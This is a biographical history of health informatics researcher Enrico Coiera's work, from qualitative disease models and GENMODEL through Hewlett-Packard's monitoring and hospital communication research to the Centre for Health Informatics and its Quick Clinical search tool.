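# Enrico Coiera's career in health informatics, from Hewlett-Packard Laboratories to Macquarie University

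## Medical training and a doctorate in artificial intelligence

Enrico Coiera is an Australian doctor and computer scientist who directs the Centre for Health Informatics (CHI) at Macquarie University in Sydney. He began in the 1980s with programs that monitor very sick patients, later studied how hospital staff communicate, and now works largely on the safety of clinical AI and national policy for it. He also founded the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AAAiH).

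Most of the early dates below come from a biography by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025) covers the later years, up to his present post.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Medical degree, University of Sydney |
| 1988–1989 | Head of clinical computing, Royal North Shore Hospital, Sydney |
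| 1989 | Doctoral thesis in computer science, University of New South Wales (UNSW) |
| 1990–1998 | Senior research scientist, Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, Bristol |
| About 2000 | Founding of CHI at UNSW |
| 2014 to present | Macquarie University, after CHI moved there |

Health informatics is the study of how people create, share and use health information and knowledge, with or without computers. Coiera plays down the role of computers, writing in *Introduction to Health Informatics* (1997–2014), an excerpt from his textbook, that the field is "as much about computers as cardiology is about stethoscopes". Its tools include clinical guidelines, patient records and standard medical vocabularies, and he dates its birth to the day a clinician first made notes on one patient and used them to treat the next. *Health informatics* (2002), his short article for the *Medical Journal of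 Australia*, describes the field's aim as fixing the "pathologies" in the information systems that support care. His doctorate was narrower, an AI research project on how a program should represent disease.

### From medicine to computer science

AMIA dates Coiera's Sydney medical degree to 1982, but a later biography, *Professor Enrico Coiera*, gives 1984. AMIA's account is about twenty years older, which makes its date slightly more likely to be right.

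After graduating he started a master's degree in biomedical engineering at UNSW "because nobody would teach a doctor how to use a computer", he told Macquarie University. By his own account he was not a technical sort of person and went into computing because he could see it would change medicine. Macquarie University lists only the medical degree and the doctorate among his qualifications, so he presumably left the master's for the PhD. From 1988 to 1989 he ran the Clinical Computing Division at Royal North Shore Hospital, which must have overlapped with the end of his thesis work.

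AMIA dates Coiera's PhD to 1989. Macquarie University dates it to 1990, as does his old department at UNSW in *Enrico Coiera (PhD 1990)*. In a review published in 1992, Coiera dates his thesis, *Reasoning with qualitative disease histories for diagnostic patient monitoring*, to 1989. It would explain both dates if he finished the thesis in 1989 and received the degree in 1990.

### Medical AI in the 1980s

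When Coiera began his doctorate, medical AI programs were usually rule-based expert systems, which hold a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules such as "if these findings, then this conclusion". The best known was MYCIN, which gave advice on serious infections. Wyatt, of University College London, credits its developers with much of the boom that followed, because they published their methods and made EMYCIN, a general tool for building such systems, widely available.

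These programs did well within their subject but failed abruptly at its limits. A doctor who meets an unusual case can fall back on general knowledge of how the body works, which a list of rules lacks. Coiera illustrated this gap in his 1992 review, *The qualitative representation of physical systems*, with a link from CASNET, a program for the eye disease glaucoma. CASNET connected raised pressure on the head of the optic nerve to reduced blood supply there, with a strength of 0.9. The number meant that one tends to follow the other, but the program could not explain why, because nothing in it represented a blood vessel as a tube that narrows when squeezed.

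The omission causes the most trouble when a patient has several diseases at once. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker give the simple example of one disease that raises the blood level of an ion and another that lowers it. A patient with both may have a normal reading, but no sensible rule would link either disease to a normal reading. Any sizeable field has far too many combinations of diseases to write a separate rule for each. Treatment causes the same masking, since much of it aims to bring abnormal measurements back to normal, and nearly every patient in intensive care is under treatment.

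Isaac Kohane identified time as another gap in his 1987 report, *Temporal Reasoning in Medical Expert Systems*. He argued that much of what distinguishes one disease process from another is the timing of its events, so a knowledge base without time omits useful diagnostic knowledge.

One remedy was to give the program a model of the body. Kuipers and Kassirer (1984) argued that a medical program needed some sort of causal model to reach expert level. Szolovits and Pauker were more doubtful about reasoning from first principles in every case. They pointed out that doctors do not understand enough of medicine to write the equations, and that the good models that do exist, such as those of the circulation, require more detail than anyone can collect at the bedside.

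### Qualitative models and disease histories

A qualitative model avoids part of this difficulty by not using exact numbers. Coiera gives the example of a child throwing a ball. The child knows neither the ball's mass nor the equations of motion, but can still predict that the ball will rise and roughly which way it will go.

The version he used was QSIM, a simulation program that the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers published in 1986. In QSIM each quantity has a value, which is either a landmark (such as zero or "full") or somewhere between two landmarks, and a direction, which is increasing, steady or decreasing. A model is a set of relations among the quantities. Kraan, Richards and Kuipers (1991), in *Automatic Abduction of Qualitative Models*, use the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The more water the tub holds, the faster it drains, and the amount of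 water changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow. If the tub starts empty, these relations allow three outcomes, and numbers would be needed to choose between them: the level settles below the rim, it settles exactly at the rim, or the tub overflows.

Coiera built a model of this kind for electrolyte balance, the body's regulation of salts such as sodium and potassium, in intensive care patients. It became the basis of an expert system for monitoring them, according to UNSW's *Qualitative Models for Intensive Care Patients*. AI researchers already considered electrolytes a good test case. *Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders* (1982) reports that the subject was chosen deliberately because it posed "just the right challenges". Ramesh Patil's program ABEL worked on the same disorders with five layers of description, from clinical associations at the top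 to biochemistry at the bottom. According to Szolovits and Pauker, ABEL tended to go to the bottom layer as soon as any finding failed to fit, so every unusual patient took a lot of computation to analyse.

Coiera proposed an approach between rules and full physiological models, in which a monitor reasons with disease histories. A disease history describes the course of a disease as a sequence of qualitative states, such as a potassium level that rises and then holds steady while another quantity falls. In *Monitoring diseases with empirical and model-generated histories* (1990), he reasoned that a monitor has to follow several diseases at once, and that each disease is usually familiar even though the combination may be new. The monitor doesn't need to work out the familiar diseases from physiology each time. The model can generate a history for each disease, and the monitor can then reason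 with those histories. They contain more information than rules because they include time, and they take less computation to use than the model that produced them.

Histories are harder to use when diseases overlap. In a linear system, two disturbances together have an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects, so a program can add their histories. In a non-linear system the disturbances may interact, and the sum can be wrong. Coiera showed that in such systems histories alone support only restricted predictions, and he used this result to specify when a monitor must return to the full model. He extended the analysis to poorly understood diseases, whose histories have to come from observation. Even in a linear system, adding "rising" to "falling" may give rising, falling or steady. Szolovits and Pauker's masked ion is an example of this ambiguity, though a program that adds histories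 at least includes "steady" as a possible outcome.

He put the argument in more general terms in *Intermediate depth representations* (1992), borrowing from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch the idea that people find some middle level of description the most economical (we say "chair" more readily than "furniture" or "kitchen chair"). Deep models solve problems that shallow patterns cannot, but they take more computation, and no single level covers a whole field. A program therefore needs several levels and a principled test for moving between them. ABEL went deeper whenever it found a mismatch with the data, whereas Coiera's test depended on the mathematics connecting the histories to the model behind them, which is a better-founded reason for deeper analysis. How much work his test saves depends on how often real patients have non-linear cases, which a formal argument cannot determine.

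### GENMODEL, a program that learns models

All of this assumes that somebody has written the model, which is slow and difficult work. Coiera's answer was GENMODEL, a program he described in a UNSW technical report in 1989. QSIM takes a model and produces behaviour. GENMODEL goes the other way, from observed behaviour to a model. Hau and Coiera (1997), in *Learning Qualitative Models of Dynamic Systems*, set out the procedure, which needs only a list of measured quantities and a sequence of states giving each quantity's value and direction:

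1. List every relation that could hold among the quantities. There are five kinds of relation between two quantities (that they rise and fall together, for example, or that one is the rate of change of the other) and two kinds among three quantities, addition and multiplication.
2. Take the patient's states one at a time and test every relation on the list against each.
3. Delete any relation that a state contradicts.
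4. Remove duplicates, such as b + c = a and c + b = a. Whatever remains is the model.

Hau and Coiera work through the addition relations for three quantities in a single state, where a is 0 and decreasing, b is −3 and decreasing, and c is 3 and steady. An addition with three letters can be written in six ways, which give three different equations.

| Candidate | With the values put in | Result |
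|---|---|---|
| a + b = c | 0 + (−3) = −3, but c is 3 | Deleted |
| a + c = b | 0 + 3 = 3, but b is −3 | Deleted |
| b + c = a | −3 + 3 = 0, and a is 0 | Kept |

The directions are also consistent, since a decreasing quantity plus a steady one gives a decreasing total. Of the additions, only b + c = a remains.

However, one state is rarely enough to rule out accidental relations. The relation "a and b rise and fall together" also passes here, because both happen to be decreasing. If c increases in the next state while b holds steady, a must increase without b, and the program deletes the relation. Fewer accidental relations remain when the patient's behaviour is more varied.

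For n quantities, the list in step 1 has at most 5n(n−1) + 2n(n−1)(n−2) entries. Three quantities give 30 + 12 = 42, and eight give 952. A model is any selection from the list, so 42 entries allow 2 to the power of 42 models, more than four trillion. GENMODEL doesn't have to search through these models, because it tests each relation separately and discards any that fails once. Hau and Coiera proved that the running time grows no faster than the ninth power of n in the worst case, and that the program will find a correct model whenever one can be expressed in QSIM's terms.

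GENMODEL also learns from positive examples only, meaning states that actually occurred, which was a practical advantage over its early rivals. It needed three states to work out the relations that govern liquid in a U-shaped tube, a standard exercise. Hau and Coiera report that the general-purpose learning program GOLEM needed six more, all impossible states that someone had to invent by hand, and that a method modelled on natural selection took 17 real states and 78 impossible ones. Schut and Bredeweg (1996), in *An overview of approaches to qualitative model construction*, name GENMODEL as the earliest system to learn qualitative models by inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples. They describe MISQ, the program in the bathtub paper, as an extension of GENMODEL.

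The method has limits, some of which matter in medicine. GENMODEL looks only for relations among the quantities it receives, so its model cannot include an unmeasured hormone, even one that strongly affects the other quantities. When the data are limited, too many relations remain consistent with them. Kraan and colleagues found that without the units of measurement, MISQ could not distinguish the amount of water in the bathtub from the outflow, and it returned six models instead of one. Ramachandran (1994), in *Learning Qualitative Models*, objected that programs of this family produce a single model, while many systems obey different relations in different conditions. Water heated in a closed container needs three models, depending on whether it has reached boiling point and whether any liquid is left. A patient who goes from stable to shocked may well need more than one model too.

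The original procedure permanently removes a relation after a single contradictory state. That is reasonable for textbook examples but unsuitable for a hospital monitor, where noise from a patient's movement or a loose sensor can produce a false reading at any time. Coiera and David Hau later changed the program to delete a relation only when contradictions reach a set share of the states, and they tried this version on recordings from six patients during cardiac bypass surgery.

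## Patient monitoring and hospital communication research at Hewlett-Packard

Hau and Coiera did this work at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol, which Coiera joined in 1990. Besides computers and printers, the company sold bedside monitors to hospitals. Coiera told Macquarie University that the monitoring business was large and successful, and he was investigating how to add AI "smarts" to its products. That meant modelling how the body works and how doctors make decisions, so the job followed directly from his PhD.

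Coiera stayed at Hewlett-Packard for eight years, according to AMIA's dates. UNSW and the Broad Institute's speaker biography, *Enrico Coiera*, give ten years, which is probably rounding. UNSW also calls him a project manager, and he signed a 1998 paper as senior project manager, so he presumably moved from research into running projects. According to AIMed's short biography, *Enrico Coiera*, he led programmes in patient monitoring and clinical communication, as well as an "anaesthesia workstation" project.

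### Alarms and the anaesthetist's plan

An ordinary monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, whatever the reason. A patient who turns over in bed may set it off because their heart rate briefly jumps. Uckun (1994), in *Intelligent systems in patient monitoring and therapy management*, uses this example to explain intelligent alarms, which would ignore the jump if other information accounted for it. His survey covered 32 projects as they stood in 1992, including an "Intelligent alarm technology project" in Bristol run by Coiera, Higgins, Vanessa Tombs and others. Almost none of the systems was in clinical use, and no team had run a randomised trial. Uckun also noted that the two operating theatre projects looked for faults in the breathing equipment, and that nobody was working on monitoring the anaesthetised patient.

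Coiera and his colleague Simon Lewis designed a system for that purpose. *System for monitoring a procedure* (Coiera and Lewis, 2000), a European patent that Hewlett-Packard applied for in March 1994, describes it in detail. The system probably came out of the anaesthesia workstation project, though the patent doesn't use that name.

They started from the problem that a monitor can't distinguish a change that begins in the patient from one the anaesthetist has caused. For example, flushing the arterial pressure line with saline distorts the signal and can trigger a false alarm for high blood pressure. To distinguish the two, a monitor would need a record of the anaesthetist's actions, which anaesthetists rarely have time to type in during an operation.

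Their answer was to use the anaesthetist's own plan. The screen shows it as a loose-leaf book with a pair of pages for each phase of the anaesthetic, such as induction (putting the patient to sleep) and maintenance. Outstanding tasks are on the left-hand page. When the anaesthetist ticks one with an electronic pen, it moves to the right-hand page and the system logs the time, so the checklist doubles as the record of the operation. Ticking a task or turning to a new phase can also change the alarm limits. Carbon dioxide in the patient's breath normally goes outside the usual range during induction, so the limits are wider then than during maintenance. The system detects some completed steps automatically. For example, it uses the arrival of an ECG signal to infer that the electrodes are attached.

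This takes much less computation than the disease models in Coiera's thesis, because the plan supplies context that the program would otherwise have to infer from physiology. The patent describes how to connect the system to Hewlett-Packard's existing monitor but reports no trial on patients.

### Learning from six heart operations

In his study with David Hau, Coiera returned to physiological models. Hau wrote a master's thesis on the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994, and he and Coiera then published a journal paper. The publisher's citation gives the year as 1997. The journal's PDF has 1993 printed at the top, which must be an error, since they submitted the paper in September 1995.

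Most earlier work on learning qualitative models had used artificial data. To see what would happen with real data, Hau and Coiera recorded eight signals, sampled once a second, from six patients undergoing heart surgery. The signals included heart rate, blood pressure, stroke volume (the blood pumped per beat) and cardiac output (the blood pumped per minute). Each recording lasted 1,000 seconds. Five patients supplied one recording each, and the sixth supplied six to show how a model changes over time in one person.

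GENMODEL needs states such as "rising" or "steady", so the signals had to be converted first. Filters removed artefacts and smoothed the curves. A second program then marked a new state whenever a signal changed direction, grouping changes that came close together. Hau and Coiera ran every recording at six levels of smoothing. Heavier smoothing hides brief changes and leaves slow ones.

The researchers set GENMODEL's noise tolerance at 20% of the states in a recording and added a check on units. Heart rate (beats per minute) times stroke volume (litres per beat) gives litres per minute, the unit for cardiac output, so the program keeps that relation as a candidate. Heart rate plus stroke volume combines incompatible units, so the program rejects it before processing any data. The unit check and the removal of duplicates reduced the 952 possible relations among eight signals to 99.

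One patient's results show how much depended on the smoothing. He was a 66-year-old man taking beta-blockers, which kept his heart rate nearly constant.

| Length of smoothing filter | Relations learned | Judged correct | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 seconds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 241 seconds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 601 seconds | 7 | 4 | 3 |

With the shortest filter, the program found one correct relation, that stroke volume and cardiac output rise and fall together, as they should when the heart rate is steady. It also found two spurious relations that contradicted each other. In one, central venous pressure rose as the gap between skin and core temperature widened, and in the other it fell. The pressure and the temperature gap hardly changed, so few states counted against either relation, and the 20% tolerance allowed both. With the longest filter, the program found the Frank–Starling law,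 that the heart pumps out more blood when more returns to it.

The other patient they describe at length had low blood pressure after his bypass because of a poor graft and possibly too little circulating blood. In his case, the program learned that heart rate rose as cardiac output fell. Hau and Coiera attributed this partly to the body's normal compensation for blood loss and partly to a drug he was receiving to stimulate his heart.

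These results are encouraging, but "correct" is a fairly generous label. Hau and Coiera had calculated cardiac output by multiplying heart rate and stroke volume, so finding that relation again was not a discovery, and some of the models still lacked it. They judged other relations by explaining them from the patient's history, which is easier after seeing the result.

Their main conclusion was that learning could not be separated from the step of turning data into states, though earlier researchers had assumed it could. Noise got through the filters into the states, where it could cause true relations to be deleted or false ones to be kept. The choice of time scale mattered even more. The temperature gap responds late, for instance, so relations involving it generally appeared only with heavy smoothing. Better filters might deal with the noise, but no filter can determine the right time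 scale, because that depends on what the investigator is looking for.

A change in the patient's condition during a recording caused a further problem. If a patient begins to lose blood halfway through, the program deletes the relations that held before the bleeding, having already deleted those that hold only after it. It may be left with almost no relations, which is broadly consistent with Ramachandran's objection. Hau and Coiera suggested that a monitor could use this effect by continuing to learn new models and treating the failure of an established relation as a sign that the patient had changed. That would reverse the approach of Coiera's thesis, which started from stored disease histories. They left the idea for further work.

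### Ten staff at Frenchay Hospital

Coiera's other programme at Hewlett-Packard was on how hospital staff communicate. It began with 23 interviews at two American and two British hospitals. Staff felt that communication problems were more frequent than problems accessing information, and did more harm to their work.

Between March and June 1995, Coiera and Tombs then shadowed eight doctors and two nurses at Frenchay, a 500-bed teaching hospital in Bristol, for two to four hours each. The subjects wore small radio microphones, and the researchers kept a log and interviewed them afterwards. They published the results in the *BMJ* in 1998 as *Communication behaviours in a hospital setting*.

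Coiera and Tombs counted 96 call events (attempts to use the telephone or paging system) in 29 hours and 40 minutes, or one every 18.5 minutes. The caller reached somebody in 71 cases (74%). The usual rate was probably lower, because the subjects answered all 21 pages they received while someone was watching them, but their colleagues answered only three of the nine pages the subjects sent.

Doctors at Frenchay made 43 calls and received 23, so they caused about twice as many interruptions by telephone and pager as they received, whereas earlier research had treated paging as a burden on doctors. The Frenchay researchers left out conversations in person because they could not separate them reliably.

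Some of the traffic came from tasks that should have taken one call. A senior medical registrar (a specialist in training) spent 54 minutes booking a single CT scan. He made eight telephone calls, three of which failed to connect, sent one page, and had to speak to various administrators, radiographers and radiologists. A nurse trying to arrange an endoscopy sent two pages that nobody answered, rang a clinic twice and still had no booking.

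Coiera and Tombs attribute the interruptions to the type of communication that staff chose. A telephone call is synchronous, meaning that both people take part at once, so it interrupts the person being called. Email and written notes are asynchronous, because the recipient decides when to read and reply. Staff seemed to prefer synchronous methods even when a note would have done, partly because the hospital had neither voicemail nor email. They also wanted to know that a message had arrived before they crossed a task off their list, and they couldn't be sure of this if they left a note at the ward desk. Most staff rarely thought about how a call would affect the other person. Coiera and Tombs describe this behaviour as "habitual and selfish", though some experienced staff were exceptions.

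They also give a kinder explanation for some of it, which is that clinical problems are often poorly defined and a doctor may work out the question by talking to a colleague. None of the ten consulted a textbook or journal during the study.

About a quarter of the call events were attempts to find out who held a particular role, such as the cardiac surgeon on call. Role-based contact means reaching whoever currently holds a role without needing to know their name. The hospital's directory listed some roles but not their responsibilities. A specialist nurse who saw only elderly patients kept receiving pages about other people.

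Some doctors also ignored a single page from their own ward, assuming that a nurse would page twice if the problem was urgent. This seems unsafe, since in earlier research, problems that nurses considered non-urgent needed a doctor's assessment as often as those they considered urgent. In another case, a consultant's request to transfer a patient went through at least two intermediaries and arrived so distorted that it could have endangered the patient.

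Coiera and Tombs acknowledge that they watched only a small group of volunteers, who probably behaved differently because they were being observed, and that they found no evidence that patients came to harm. The study is good evidence that such problems occur, but it doesn't show how common they are in other hospitals.

### A directory of roles

Coiera's *Clinical communication*, a 1996 paper on the same fieldwork, counts 12 staff instead of ten because it includes two radiographers. It also identifies points where role-based contact can fail. Workers make more calls when they don't know which role handles a task, who holds that role that day, or what information that person will want before agreeing to help.

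The paper then describes a prototype that Coiera developed with Lewis, Ajay Gupta, Paola Dotti and Marcel Jansen to close these gaps. Each user carried a digital mobile phone and a palmtop computer with a pen. These connected to a server and to the hospital's telephone exchange, so people could also use the system from ordinary desk phones.

The central feature was a directory similar to the Yellow Pages. Users chose a role, and the system called whoever held it. If that person could not be reached, the system tried the next name on the list. An entry could also include what the caller should have ready. With such a directory, the Frenchay registrar might have booked his scan in one call, if someone had kept the list up to date.

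Voice messages and email went to one mailbox, with acknowledgement of receipt. Before answering a call, the receiver could see who was calling, how urgent it was and which of their roles it concerned. Users could set policies, for example to accept only urgent calls or divert the rest to a colleague. The hospital could also set policies, which overrode personal ones.

Coiera uses a cardiac arrest to show how the parts would work together. The system pages whoever holds each role on the emergency team and sends them the location. If someone doesn't acknowledge the page, the system calls another person who can fill that role. A coordinator follows the replies on a screen.

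Coiera and Gupta's European patent application for the communication system dates from March 1996. According to AMIA, Hewlett-Packard obtained two worldwide patents from Coiera's work, one on role-based communication and the other on "guideline-based information systems", which may refer to the anaesthesia design. In the *BMJ* paper, Coiera and Tombs recommend many of the prototype's features. They worked for the company seeking the patent, which is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, though hardly about their call counts.

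It is doubtful whether the prototype ever became a product. In 1996 Coiera wrote that a formal clinical trial was still being planned. Four years later he and a Hewlett-Packard colleague, Julie Parker, reviewed the likely effects of mobile phones and messaging in hospitals without mentioning a trial. The patents show only that the company thought the ideas worth protecting.

### Interruptions, memory and conversation

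Parker and Coiera (2000), in *Improving Clinical Communication*, used psychology to explain what Coiera and Tombs had seen. Their argument is based on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. An item lasts about 20 seconds there unless the person keeps rehearsing it, and an interruption stops the rehearsal. A doctor who stops to answer a page on the way to order a blood test may forget to order it.

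Interruptions may also lead people to confuse intending to do something with having done it. A nurse who mistakes a planned dose for one already given will leave it out, and one who makes the opposite mistake will give it twice. Parker and Coiera expected routine tasks to suffer most. Junior doctors do many of these tasks and have had less practice, and at Frenchay they also received the most calls.

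This makes the "selfish" caller easier to understand. Someone whose memory is full has good reason to finish a task at once, and a telephone call allows this if the other person answers. A message helps less, because the sender can't be sure that anyone has taken the task over. The acknowledgements "delivered", "read" and "I will do it" give different assurances, and perhaps only the last lets the sender stop thinking about the task.

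Parker and Coiera were also more cautious about mobile phones than the *BMJ* paper, which had suggested that phones might help. Phones should reduce failed calls, but they also make it easier to ring someone about a matter that would otherwise have waited, and every additional call is another interruption. All of this was still hypothesis, since the memory research came mostly from laboratories. Parker and Coiera asked for studies of memory errors on real wards, with comparisons before and after a hospital introduced new technology.

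In *When conversation is better than computation* (2000), Coiera proposed modelling the common ground between a computer system and its users to help decide whether a problem calls for a computer system or for better communication. Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation share and can take for granted. It lets two doctors who know the same patient settle a question in a few words, and if one misunderstands, the other can explain. A blood result suits a database because it has an agreed meaning, while an unusual case probably suits a conversation because the doctors are still working out what to ask.

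Parker and Coiera cite a study of a hospital with a well-established computer record, where about half of all information exchanges still took place face to face. This supports Coiera's view that talk is important, but it doesn't prove that conversation was the better choice each time, since people also talk out of habit or because the record is awkward to use.

### The textbook

While in Bristol, Coiera also wrote for doctors with no background in computing. He published an introduction to medical informatics in the *BMJ* in 1995, and AMIA lists explaining the internet to clinicians among the main themes of his writing. In 1997 he brought this material together in a textbook, *Guide to Medical Informatics, the Internet and Telemedicine*, which AMIA describes as the basis for many courses. The book, titled *Guide to Health Informatics* in later editions, has reached a third edition and been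 translated into several languages.

The second edition has a chapter on communication, *Communicating*. It includes an experiment in which clinicians saw the same preliminary trial results in four formats and had to decide whether to stop the trial. They decided correctly 82% of the time with icons, 68% with tables, and 56% with pie charts or bar graphs.

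## The Centre for Health Informatics at UNSW and Macquarie

Coiera returned to Sydney at the end of the 1990s. Hovenga, a colleague in the field, writes in her history *The Australasian Health Informatics Association from 2001* that UNSW's medical faculty appointed him to Australia's first chair in medical informatics in 1999, and that he and Branko Celler, a biomedical engineer, co-founded CHI the same year.

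Other sources disagree on both points. A short biography on the Australasian Computer Science Week conference website also gives 1999 but names only Coiera as founder, as does Macquarie University. The centre's own staff give 2000, in Coiera's 2006 slides, *Harnessing the Bibliome*, and in a fuller account by Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2007), *The Centre for Health Informatics at the University of New South Wales*. An early biography instead mentions a Centre for Health Telematics, possibly the same group's first name. UNSW may have agreed to the centre in 1999 and opened it in 2000. Only Hovenga names a co-founder, but her version is plausible because she worked closely with both men and the centre drew its staff from medicine and engineering.

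Coiera proposed a professional college in 2001. Australia had no recognised training for people who ran hospital computing projects, and many of the projects were failing. Coiera later wrote in *Why e-health is so hard* that the work is "no game for amateurs". To choose the college's first members, Coiera, Celler, Hovenga and three others listed 50 people in the field, asked them to nominate more, and had them vote for the top 20. Those 20 became the founding fellows of the Australasian College of Health Informatics in 2002, and Coiera became its first president.

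### Choosing what to study

By 2006 CHI had 25 research staff and more than $10 million in competitive grants. Coiera and colleagues reasoned that research may take a decade or more to affect health care, so a centre has to pick problems that will matter later. Nobody can predict that far ahead with much confidence. They therefore planned for four possible futures, which differ in how stable conditions are and how far the health system can change. (ICT in the first stands for information and communication technology.)

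| Scenario | What happens | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Making ICT work | Conditions are stable and services change gradually | Find out why computer systems succeed or fail, and improve them |
| New ways | An ageing population and staff shortages force services to change radically | Design ways of working that are only possible with computers |
| Turbulence systems | A pandemic or hurricane hits a health system that has prepared | Build tools that detect and manage such shocks |
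| All hands on deck | A similar shock hits a system that has not prepared | Stop research and help in the health services |

Every programme had to suit at least one of the first three. The staff then used a matrix to check that they had the skills for the work. The matrix paired two problems, decision-making and communication, with the research methods needed to study them, such as computer simulation.

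The communication research continued work Coiera had begun at Frenchay, with observations in emergency departments and on intensive care ward rounds. For the turbulence scenario, the centre worked on detecting outbreaks. Its researchers were developing a template of the expected course of each main type of infection, which a program could compare with daily counts from hospitals and laboratories. The templates resemble the disease histories in Coiera's thesis, but describe populations instead of patients. Real outbreaks are too rare to tune such a system, so the researchers needed simulated ones.

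The scheme can't have excluded much, because almost any medical software can count as help with a decision. CHI also worked on three-dimensional lung scans and on a model of particles lodging in a tumour's blood vessels. The matrix was probably more useful for finding gaps in the centre's skills than for turning projects down.

### Quick Clinical

CHI's best-documented product from these years is Quick Clinical, a search tool for doctors. According to Coiera's slides, doctors have up to six questions per patient but look for answers to only about a third of them, and spend about two minutes on a search.

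A Quick Clinical user first chooses a search profile for the type of question (the cause of a disease, diagnosis, treatment, prescribing or patient education), then types up to four keywords. In *Protocol for the Quick Clinical study*, Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues (2006) give the example of a 32-year-old woman with her fourth episode of pelvic pain in six months and normal test results. A GP who wonders about psychological and social causes would choose the "etiology" profile and enter "pelvic pain", "pathology" and "psychosocial".

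The profile determines which sources the program searches, such as the research database PubMed or Australian treatment guidelines. It also adds search terms and translates the query into the form each source requires. For a question about diagnosis, the added terms include "sensitivity" and "specificity", the standard measures of a test's accuracy, which steer the search towards studies of diagnostic tests. *Architecture for Knowledge-Based and Federated Search of Online Clinical Evidence* (Coiera, Walther and colleagues, 2005) describes the design. The program is essentially a rule-based expert system, a kind of program whose limits Coiera had criticised in his thesis work. However, its rules are about searching, so a gap in them is less dangerous than a gap in rules about disease.

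Coiera and colleagues reported in 2007 that Quick Clinical made decisions 20% more accurate and took an average of 4.5 minutes, compared with 6.6 minutes for standard online methods (6.8 in the slides). The figures appear to come from a laboratory experiment in which 75 clinicians answered eight clinical questions before and after searching. Coiera, Westbrook and Rogers (2008) explain in *Clinical decision velocity is increased* that half the design compared two search tools, with each clinician randomly assigned either Quick Clinical or a plain version that searched the same sources without profiles.

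| Clinicians | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hospital doctors | 35% | 50% |
| 18 GPs | 41% | 55% |
| 31 clinical nurse consultants | 17% | 46% |

*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020) reports that the clinicians answered 174 of 600 questions (29%) correctly before searching and 298 (50%) afterwards. This gain came from searching in general, since the Quick Clinical group got 52.2% right after searching and the plain group 54.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. (Both figures are above 50%, presumably because the later analysis left some answers out.) The whole gain was therefore wrongly credited to Quick Clinical in the 2007 account.

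The evidence on speed is much better. Quick Clinical users needed 3.0 searches per question, against 5.5 for the plain version. They also found 58.2% of their correct answers within two minutes, compared with 32.9%. On these figures, a doctor who stopped searching after two minutes would have answered about 30% of the questions correctly with Quick Clinical and about 18% with the plain version.

Searching also led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. In another 40% they were wrong both before and after searching, and they felt confident about more than half of those answers. Annie Lau and Coiera modelled how the clinicians' beliefs changed as they read, and the model predicted 73.3% of the final answers without using the content of the documents. Clinicians tended to keep their initial beliefs, a bias called anchoring that a faster search tool does not correct.

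In *Long-Term Patterns of Online Evidence Retrieval Use in General Practice*, Magrabi, Westbrook and colleagues (2008) followed 59 GPs in ordinary practice for a year and found that they searched less after the first months. Each made about ten searches a month at first, 4.4 in the third month, and between 0.4 and 2.6 a month after that. The GPs saw roughly 600 patients a month, so even 2.6 searches is only about one for every 230 patients. They were also keener than most GPs, since 81% said they already used online evidence during consultations, compared with 17% of Australian GPs.

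Such low use undermines an economic argument in the 2007 account, because Quick Clinical can save time only in consultations where GPs use it. Coiera and colleagues estimated that adding one minute to every GP consultation in Australia would require 800 more doctors, and presented Quick Clinical as saving two minutes per consultation.

The centre had also planned a direct test of whether the tool changed treatment. The 2006 protocol describes a trial in which 200 GPs would either receive Quick Clinical for a year or go without it, and the researchers would compare their prescriptions in areas where the evidence had recently shifted, such as preventive inhalers for asthma. The trial started in May 2005 with 203 volunteers. Magrabi's 59 GPs used the tool over the same 12 months, so they were probably the trial's intervention group, but her paper describes an uncontrolled study and doesn't compare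 prescriptions, which leaves open whether the tool changed treatment. The protocol also discloses that UNSW and some of the researchers stood to gain if the tool sold.

### Errors that hospital computers cause

The question of why one hospital uses a system and another ignores it had come up in an earlier evaluation of an online evidence service for about 55,000 clinicians in New South Wales. Monthly use per 100 clinicians ranged from about 1 to more than 1,100 across hospitals. The technology was the same everywhere, so the differences seemed to come from local culture, such as whether a respected colleague promoted the service.

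Coiera drew on this result in a *BMJ* article about the future of medicine, *Four rules for the reinvention of health care* (2004). His argument was sociotechnical, meaning that he treated a technology and the people, teams and routines around it as one system. He proposed four rules:

1. Technical systems have social consequences. In Kenya, researchers on motorbikes went to the sites of injuries to record them for a computer database. Village elders reported fewer assaults on women, because attackers thought an official was putting their names into a computer.
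2. Social systems have technical consequences. The best predictor of whether staff use email is whether their manager does.
3. Designers should therefore design the roles and routines along with the software.
4. To do this, they need to know how people and technologies interact, including how much interruption a clinician's memory can take.

In the same year, *Some unintended consequences of information technology in health care* (Ash, Berg and Coiera, 2004) applied this thinking to hospital record and ordering systems. Joan Ash, an American informatics researcher, told Managed Care how the paper came about (*Can Computers 'Do No Harm'?*). At a conference in Germany with 500 participants, only three people attended a session on sociotechnical issues: Ash, the Dutch sociologist Marc Berg and Coiera. All three had been observing hospitals and had seen "funny things happening that really are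 not good". Ash puts the meeting in 2004, but it was probably earlier, since the paper came out in the spring of that year.

The three divided the errors into two classes. The first occurs when people enter or retrieve information. For example, Ash later said that on visits to American hospitals, she and her colleagues saw a clinician enter an order for the wrong patient at least once an hour, though the clinician usually noticed and corrected the mistake. The second occurs in the communication and coordination the system is supposed to support. Managed Care describes a 74-year-old man who received a double dose of an antibiotic, partly because the emergency department and the ward used ordering systems that did not share information.

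From field observation in three countries, they could show that these errors happen and suggest why, but they had no data on how often. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2007) set out to measure the problem in US hospitals in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* because nobody had done so. Ash credits the 2004 paper with helping researchers win grants on the subject. She later helped write safety guides that the US government published for hospitals.

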